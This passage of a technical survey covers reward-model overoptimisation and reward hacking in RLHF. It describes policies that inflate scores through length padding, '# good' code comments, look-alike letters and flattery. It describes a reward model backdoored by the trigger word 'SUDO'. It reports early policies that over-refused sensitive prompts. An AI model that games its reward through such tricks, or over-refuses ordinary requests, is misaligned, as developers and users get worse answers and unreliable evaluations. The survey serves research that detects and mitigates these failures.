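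Their formula also predicts the effect of collecting new labels during training. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by b × d × ln k. Regular relabeling would then reduce the loss from b but not the loss that noise causes through a. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction without testing it, and it must fail for very short rounds.

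### Tests with reward models trained on human choices

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the same effect in reward models trained on real people's choices. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The first model supplied the reward for training the policy, and the second only scored the results. Both scores should rise if the policy is really improving, but only the first model's score should keep rising if the policy is exploiting quirks of that model's half of the data.

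The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers tried seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger ones were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did badly when a 52-billion-parameter model scored them.

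This test probably understates the problem. Both reward models started from the same kind of language model and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so they are likely to share many mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, a policy can exploit this and the two scores will still agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Christian and colleagues' work on biases inherited from pretraining makes it seem likely. The policies in these tests also wrote at most 32 tokens per response, which left little room for padding.

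To measure a policy's improvement without relying on a second reward model, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to versions of it saved at different points in training and choose between their replies. These choices showed a large improvement, but the reward model had predicted a much larger one. Part of the gap came from a difference between training and the test, rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. During training the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had written, while in the test it took part in the whole conversation. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, a good part of the gap disappeared.

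Their reward model was also less accurate on better responses. It predicted 74% of people's choices between responses from the earliest models, 70% between responses improved by best-of-n sampling, and 67% between responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves, even if the policy isn't exploiting its errors.

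Many of the policies that Bai and colleagues trained at an earlier stage of their project gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers think they had over-optimised for harmlessness. A policy can easily learn to get an excellent harmlessness score by refusing or deflecting. The crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so their data contained little about what a really good reply to a difficult message looks like. The policy's scores on these prompts were near the top of the range in the reward model's data. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

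### How much further more comparisons let a policy go

Gao and colleagues found that data helped but couldn't say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) )

The smaller of K and M sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. If M is small, moving further gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation.

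Their derivation treats training as a choice among many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of these responses suits any given prompt. The KL limit follows from the earlier result that a gain of g standard deviations requires at least g²/2 nats. K nats therefore allow a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The limit from data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. So even a developer who knew exactly which of these responses was best couldn't gain more than about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). Combining the two limits gives

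gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. A bound of the same form holds when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama in place of labelers. The proxies came from a different family, Qwen3, and had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The Qwen3 policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies on anywhere from 600 pairs to the full set. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, to find the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach at any strength of optimisation.

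A linear fit of these peaks against √(ln M) had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise reversed about a third of the labels. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when the theory's assumptions aren't fully met.

If we ignore constants, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the ceiling by √(12.6/10.3), an increase of about 11%, and justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. A developer who pays for ten times as many labels of the same kind should therefore not expect to optimise much harder.

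The 11% is only a rough guide because it depends on the constants. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, for instance, the bound rises by about 25%. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, which fitted far worse (R² of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy). They hardly distinguish √(ln M) from plain ln M, since plain ln M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990 compared with 0.992) and slightly better with noisy labels. Under plain ln M, the increase would be 22%, so returns diminish sharply in either case.

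The theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs for labeling knows nothing about their quality. It therefore doesn't cover a developer who looks for the reward model's mistakes and collects labels there, as the Skywork team did.

### What the measurements leave out

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. Exponential tilting reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Both methods only choose among responses that the unchanged policy generated. Reinforcement learning can make a policy frequently produce responses that would never have appeared in 8,192 samples, and the reward model's training data are least informative about such responses.

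Recent reinforcement learning runs still show the rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run that trained a model on medical questions and rewarded it for satisfying rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). On a separate benchmark of hard health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation, which trains no separate reward model, also degrades at high KL divergence.

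A harder problem is that the gold rewards in both scaling studies come from another reward model. Gao and colleagues built their gold model, proxies and policies from GPT-3 models, and they acknowledge that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, the gold reward keeps rising while people would see the responses get worse, so the true peak could come earlier than the measured one. Aouad and colleagues at least used different companies' language models for their gold model and proxies, but they too leave testing with human preferences to future work.

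The riddle illustrates how imperfect a gold model can be. Of 30,000 responses, the one the small reward model scored highest called a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this response at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

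## How reward models respond to small changes in text

A reward model's errors do the most damage when a policy can trigger them easily, and a language model can easily change the wording, length and layout of its responses. Researchers test for such errors with perturbations, which are changes to a text that shouldn't affect which response people prefer, and check whether the reward model's scores or ranking change.

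### What a policy can exploit

Suppose the reference policy chooses with equal probability among 1,000 equally good wordings of an answer, and the reward model's scores for them vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score will be about 1 point above the average. A policy that always uses the top-scoring wording has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference policy. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for this divergence is only 0.14 points, so the policy gains more than 0.8 points of reward after the penalty without any improvement in quality.

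Best-of-n sampling exploits this sensitivity directly because it picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Reinforcement learning exploits it less easily. InstructGPT's policy generated only about eight responses to each prompt, so a wording that happened to score well on one prompt would rarely come up again. The sensitivity therefore mostly adds noise to training. If a harmless rewording moves a response's score from just above the expected reward to just below it, the advantage changes sign, and training makes the response less probable instead of more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that advantages with the wrong sign can lead to reward hacking, although it studies small changes to the reward model's parameters, not to the text.

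A spurious feature is a property that raises scores on many prompts without making the responses better. Length, layout and flattery are common examples. Reinforcement learning can exploit a spurious feature much more easily than a wording that happens to score well on one prompt, because the feature increases the policy's reward on many prompts.

Researchers can also search for text that fools a particular reward model, often using the model's gradients to find the words that affect the score most. A successful search proves that an error exists. But a policy learns only from scores, without the reward model's gradients, and may never write the text that the search found. (Adv-RM, a method for training reward models, has a policy do the searching.)

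### Rewording a benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to items from the original RewardBench. Most of the changes affect the chosen and rejected responses equally, so the ranking should stay the same even if a change makes the text uglier. They tested ten reward models that were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a single number and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are generative models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

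The table gives the accuracy of three of the single-number models before and after some of the changes.

| Change | GRM-Llama3-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and response | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 90% → 88% | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| One word deleted | 90% → 86% | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% |
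| A wrong letter in 30% of words | 90% → 80% | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Text converted to speech and transcribed back | 90% → 71% | 91% → 77% | 88% → 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 51% | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 96% → 32% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

Adding quotation marks had little effect on the accuracy of any of the ten models. Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е", lowered several models' accuracy almost to chance. The computer stores the two letters as different characters, so the reward model receives different tokens. Ordinary paraphrases, written by Llama-3-70B, lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75% and InternLM2's from 88% to 80%. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because an automatic paraphrase can remove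 a real difference in quality between two responses.

The larger models weren't reliably more robust. The single-number model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who chose a reward model from the original ranking could easily have picked one that others beat on slightly different text.

Some of these failures matter less for training than others. A policy can't change the prompt, so it doesn't matter much that accuracy collapsed when Wu and colleagues encoded the prompt with a simple letter-shifting cipher. A policy would also seldom write in a mixture of alphabets. The code comments are more worrying, because any policy can learn to write "# good". Eight of the ten models fell below 50% on that test, so they usually preferred the wrong code. Most of the models did nearly as well as before when "# bad" followed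 every line of both programs, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure all of the effect that small changes in text have on training. Wu and colleagues found that some changes moved the scores a lot without changing which of the two responses scored higher. PPO uses the scores themselves, so it would still reinforce an answer more or less strongly depending on its wording.

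### Training for the same score on a paraphrase

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more consistent. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which each response has numerical grades, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response. For a prompt x, a response y, its paraphrase y′ and its grade s, training minimised

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

The first term pushes the score of a response towards its grade, and the second pushes the scores of the response and its paraphrase towards each other. The researchers set α, the weight on the second term, to 10. If a response has a grade of 3 and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6, the error against the grade adds 0.04 to the loss. The gap between the two scores adds 10 × 0.36, or 3.6, so training mostly reduces this gap.

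A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the test must also measure accuracy. The table compares the new model with one trained on the grades alone, with results averaged over all the changes in reWordBench.

| RewardBench category | Standard model, original → changed text | Paraphrase-trained model, original → changed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
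| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard when the text is changed shrank by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text, and the rest from higher accuracy on the changed text. On safety prompts, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the changed text. The researchers consider accuracy on changed text the better guide, because the original benchmark has quirks that a reward model can learn.

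Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of changes, such as typos and irrelevant insertions. On Chat Hard, it helped more with those than with paraphrases, where the drop barely shrank, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same grades also helped, but less.

To test whether a more consistent reward model leads to better responses, Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a language model on the picks. The judge, Llama-3-70B, preferred the results from the more consistent reward model in every comparison, with win rates of up to 59%. Length probably doesn't explain the advantage. Among pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the win rates were 58%, 57% and 52%, though each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs. A bigger concern is that Llama-3-70B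 also wrote the paraphrases used in training, so it may have favoured a reward model shaped by its own rewording. The researchers also didn't train a policy with PPO, which would have had more chance to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

### Searching for changes that reverse a preference

In May 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich published a study of how often a deliberate search can reverse a reward model's ranking, and what changes inside the model when it does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used three kinds of perturbation:

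- **Guided paraphrases.** The researchers used gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affected the gap between the scores. GPT-4o reworded the text at those points while keeping the meaning, and the process repeated up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking reversed.
- **Added phrases.** They added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of phrases.
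- **A backdoor.** They inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt. One of the four reward models had learned from deliberately corrupted data to reverse its preferences when this word appeared.

The test pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA. The percentages below are the share of initially correct rankings that each method reversed.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrases | Harmlessness, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrases | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
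| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
| Beaver-7B, trained for safety | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Model with the backdoor | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model led RewardBench 2, so a high rank there evidently doesn't prevent these reversals. The model with the backdoor looks like the best of the four on the paraphrase and phrase tests, and it also started with the highest accuracy on both datasets, so someone who ran only those tests would have chosen it. But an attacker could control it with the single word "SUDO", which reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness data and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

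These rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the procedure kept trying until it succeeded. The TruthfulQA figures also describe a small part of the data, because both Skywork models ranked only 28% of those pairs correctly to begin with. An automatic measure of similarity to reference answers determined which responses in those pairs counted as wrong. Some edits may also have changed more than the wording. One response about drinking began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its paraphrase began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which a labeler could reasonably like less.

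### The features inside the model

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look inside the reward models. A layer of a reward model represents text as a list of a few thousand numbers, each of which usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of many more features (16,384 here), only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

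Many features that were almost never active for the original responses became strongly active for the altered ones. The researchers call these features unstable. A simple classifier used the differences between two responses' features to tell altered pairs from original pairs. It was right 94.6% of the time on guided paraphrases of the larger Skywork model's harmlessness data. A classifier given the layer's raw values was right only 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

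But this classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%. New warning and praise phrases that used none of the original vocabulary lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 83.1%.

The researchers tried two ways to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. Feature steering nearly switches off the 200 features whose activity rises most when the text is altered. Residual correction adds a learned weighted sum of all the features to the original score. This correction is trained to put altered pairs back in the right order while staying near zero for unaltered text.

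For the larger Skywork model on the harmlessness data, residual correction restored 81% of the rankings reversed by added phrases but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrases. It changed the RewardBench 2 score by no more than a point. Steering restored 25% and 30% of these rankings, respectively, and lowered the benchmark score by nearly six points. Steering worked best against the backdoor, restoring about 95% of the rankings.

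A control experiment on the model with the backdoor casts doubt on the explanation for paraphrases. Switching off 200 randomly chosen features restored 34.8% of the rankings that paraphrases had reversed, almost as many as switching off the features the researchers had identified (35.4%). Switching off random features restored only 14% of the rankings that the backdoor's trigger word had reversed. The evidence that particular features cause the failure is therefore good for the trigger word, fairly good for added phrases, and weak for paraphrases. The researchers suggest watching unstable features while a policy trains, but they haven't tried it.

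### How much of the reward came from length

Researchers have studied length more than any other spurious feature. It is hard to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's data to score 4,000 responses from a supervised model and found a strong correlation between score and length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three public datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by votes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared reward scores within each group. If a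 policy only learns to write longer answers, its average score rises but the scores within each group stay the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
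| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, practically all of the extra reward came from longer answers. This estimate is a little uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. A policy with a stronger KL penalty gave more overlap in length, and 15% of its extra reward was not explained by length. That share was higher on Stack, possibly because answers there were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

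The researchers replaced the reward model with a length-only formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as those trained on the reward model.

The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers. But the length-trained policy did better on all three datasets than choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model, even though the chosen responses were longer on WebGPT and RLCD. So the policy must have learned something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was higher for repetitive padding than for added detail, so the policy reached the target length by writing more detailed answers. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to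 53% and 51%.

These reward models were weak predictors of people's choices. The one for WebGPT predicted 61.5% of them, while a rule of always picking the longer answer predicted 55.7%. The dependence on length can be smaller with better data, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries.

### Why a small bias in the data grows

Even a weak human preference for longer answers can have a large effect on the policy. If people choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time and a reward model learns only that, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

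The reward models also exaggerated the bias toward length in the data. Within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during training. For most of them, the model never learned to score the two responses very differently. It became confident mainly on comparisons where the longer response had been labelled better, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. Length is easy to learn, so the models rely on it when subtler signs of quality are hard to learn from the data.

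*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the bias begins with labelers, who may unconsciously take a longer answer for a more complete one.

### Correcting for length and layout

A developer can try to correct for length during reinforcement learning or when training the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried both.

During PPO, researchers tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted points for length, and left long responses out of the updates. These measures usually produced shorter responses than ordinary PPO, though still longer than the starting model's, and always resulted in lower reward. Penalising or omitting long responses often stopped the reward from rising at all, as one would expect if the policy had few other ways to increase it.

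Changing the reward model's training data had a larger but less predictable effect. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62 even though the data were balanced.

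Another approach trained the reward model to rely more on the prompt by adding comparisons that ranked an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. This roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy. But the Stack policy's outputs stayed as long as before, and the RLCD policy's outputs got longer.

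Later methods build the correction into the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a term to the training loss to reduce the score's dependence on length, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. ODIN, an earlier method, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that ODIN mostly shifted the preference to medium-length responses and did little for short ones. The method proposed in that paper achieved higher win rates in evaluations that correct for length.

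None of these methods can determine from length alone whether the extra words are useful. A reward model with no correlation between score and length may score a complete answer to a medical question too low if that answer takes 300 words, but if the correlation remains, the policy may pad its answers to simple questions. The Nemotron-Cascade experiments of 2025 showed that newer reward models still have this problem.

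Layout can bias a reward model in the same way. In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of the Skywork model in the earlier table fell from 95% to 73%, apparently because its scores depended on the box as well as the mathematics. InternLM2's accuracy hardly changed, so this bias isn't inevitable.

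### Whether perturbation tests predict the trained policy

Perturbation tests take little compute compared with reinforcement learning, so they would be useful if they could predict which reward models will produce good policies. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that they might, though with a different kind of change. They paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for, and checked whether the reward model scored the right answer above the answer to the other prompt. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 53.6% of the time, compared with about 83% for people. This test complements paraphrasing tests, because a reward model that ignored the prompt could score every paraphrase consistently and still fail this one.

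Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on questions from Stack Exchange, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that had also trained on such paired prompts. On 500 questions, human raters gave the second policy's answers an average of 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. The extra training raised average reward-model accuracy across the four datasets studied only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so the improvement in usefulness would have been hard to predict from ordinary accuracy tests. The comparison involved only two reward models, and the better one had received additional training, so consistency may not explain the whole difference.

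*Reward Auditor* (2025) compared more reward models and found a strong rank correlation (−0.881) between a reward model's vulnerability to perturbations and the performance of the policy trained with it. The study also evaluated the policies under perturbed conditions, so the result shows that fragile reward models tend to produce fragile policies, but not how well those policies perform on ordinary prompts.

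*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find examples it misjudges and then trains it on them. The new reward model was more robust to perturbations, but policies trained with it were about as good as those trained with the original, or slightly better. This may be because the original policies had never exploited the errors that REFORM fixed.

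Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed test can also miss the responses that optimisation steers a model towards. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a case in robotics where a visual reward model's errors were hidden on the subset of cases that optimisation amplified.

Failing a perturbation test is therefore more informative than passing one. For example, these tests can miss length bias. A paraphrase is usually about as long as the original, and most of reWordBench's changes alter both responses in the same way, so the longer response stays longer. A reward model that favors length could pass all of those tests and still lead a policy to pad its answers.

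## Training methods that limit the harm of reward-model errors

A developer can limit the harm from a reward model's errors by correcting the model or by changing how the optimiser uses the model's scores. Training the reward model on paraphrases corrects some errors. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, though in Gao and colleagues' tests it did no better than stopping training early. Newer methods are more selective and are designed to identify either specific errors or unreliable scores.

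### Finding mistakes with a second policy

Paraphrases and typos test a reward model only against changes that a researcher thought of in advance. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly. The developer then adds these responses to the reward model's training data as examples to reject.

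The difficulty is knowing that a response is bad without asking a person. Adv-RM relies on a second reward model for this. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under test and R₂ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The searching policy receives the reward

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is higher than the average score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. If R₁ is lower than that, the policy gets a much smaller reward.

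The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. A weight this large steers the search away from responses that both reward models score highly. Suppose the two models give one response scores of 1.5 and −2, and another scores of 5 and 1.5. The gap is 3.5 in both cases, so equal weights would reward the responses equally, even though the second is probably good because both models score it highly. With λ = 10, the first response gets a reward of 21.5 and the second gets −10. In a test with a synthetic gold reward, the search succeeded 93% of the time on its training prompts with unequal weights and 16% with equal ones.

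Adv-RM keeps only responses for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high compared with the starting policy's responses. It pairs each one with an above-average response from the starting policy and labels the starting policy's response as better. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search on that model. After two rounds, the search no longer worked.

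The attacks also targeted three public reward models near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared the responses in 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people thought worse.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary training continued too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
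| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Replacing words with synonyms rarely makes a response much worse, so it rarely creates a real disagreement between the reward model's scores and people's judgments. In the synthetic test, policies trained for too long often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM found more serious failures, which differed between reward models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation.

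Bukharin and colleagues found that these attacks hardly transferred between reward models, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the searches against the Skywork model and the largest model used the 70-billion-parameter model as the second reward model, so by design they selected responses that it scored low. Still, a developer can't assume that bad responses found with one reward model will help to repair another.

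To test Adv-RM's effect on RLHF, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies. With a synthetic gold reward, Adv-RM raised the peak gold reward only slightly. Its main benefit was that the gold reward fell less after the peak. With reward models trained on a public preference dataset, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model's RewardBench score barely reflected this difference, rising only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

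The researchers used two large language models and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, rather than people, to judge these policies. One of the language models, Llama 405B, had recognised only 24% of the attacks on that reward model as successful, compared with 83% for people. An AI judge can evidently misjudge some of the same responses as a reward model.

Adv-RM tripled the compute needed for RLHF, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Most of the increase came from training the searching policy twice, which took 192 GPU hours each time. RRM, which adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts, needed less compute and was also highly competitive, but training with it was less stable.

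Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar. Adv-RM also can't find errors that both reward models share, because the searching policy gets very little reward for a bad response that both score highly.

### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging may cancel mistakes that nobody has found, whereas Adv-RM has to find a mistake before it can correct it. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying details such as the learning rate and the order of the data. They then averaged the models' parameters to get a single reward model.

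Suppose two reward models differ only in the weights of their last layer. Both give a weight of 1.0 to a feature that tracks helpfulness, but one gives 0.8 and the other −0.6 to a feature that tracks an irrelevant habit of style. Averaging the weights keeps helpfulness at 1.0 and leaves the habit with only 0.1. If both models had learned a weight of 0.8 for the habit, it would stay at 0.8 after averaging.

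In this simple case, averaging the two models' weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their scores. When the deeper layers differ too, the results are no longer equal, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. Weight averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to have weights close enough that networks with weights between theirs also work.

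To use an averaged reward model, the developer has to train several reward models but runs only the averaged one during reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues reported that a summarisation policy trained against an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single one, as judged by a language model.

### Ensembles, and the errors their members share

An ensemble keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores for each response. This makes their disagreement visible, so the optimiser can respond to it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The reward can be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

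reward = mean − λ × variance

The table applies these rules, with λ = 1, to three responses scored by three reward models. The numbers are invented.

| Response | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Odd answer that one model overrates | 0.3 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.43 |
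| Padded answer that all three overrate | 0.3 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.49 |

A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to write the odd answer. Averaging reduces that answer's advantage but still ranks it above the good one. The minimum and the penalty rank the good answer above the odd one, but every rule ranks the padded answer first. The three models agree about the padded answer, so their scores don't reveal the error.

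Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation in a synthetic setup like Gao and colleagues'. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward hacking continued wherever all the members of an ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This fits Christian and colleagues' later finding that reward models inherit biases from pretraining.

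Small disagreements between reward models are also a poor guide to quality. Bukharin and colleagues correlated the disagreement between two reward models with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 for responses from their searching policy. Penalizing disagreement on every response therefore protects against extreme cases but adds some noise to ordinary training.

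### When a small change to the reward model would reverse an update

An ensemble tests whether several reward models agree on a score. SignCert-PO, proposed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses only one reward model. It determines how much that model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would make training push the policy in the opposite direction.

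Write h for the list of features that reaches the reward model's last layer, and w for the list of weights that this layer applies to them. SignCert-PO starts from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If h̄ is the average feature list for the group, a response's advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If the weights change by a list v, the advantage changes by v · (h − h̄). For a change of a given length ε, the effect is largest when v points in the same direction as h − h̄ or the opposite one, and it then equals ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change in the weights that can bring the advantage to zero is therefore

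Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where the double bars mean length. SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with the least favourable value it could take if the weights changed by up to ε. This amounts to multiplying the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. The table shows the effect for four responses to different prompts, with ε = 0.1.

| Advantage | Distance from the group's average features | Δ | Multiplier | Advantage used in training |
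| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.6 |

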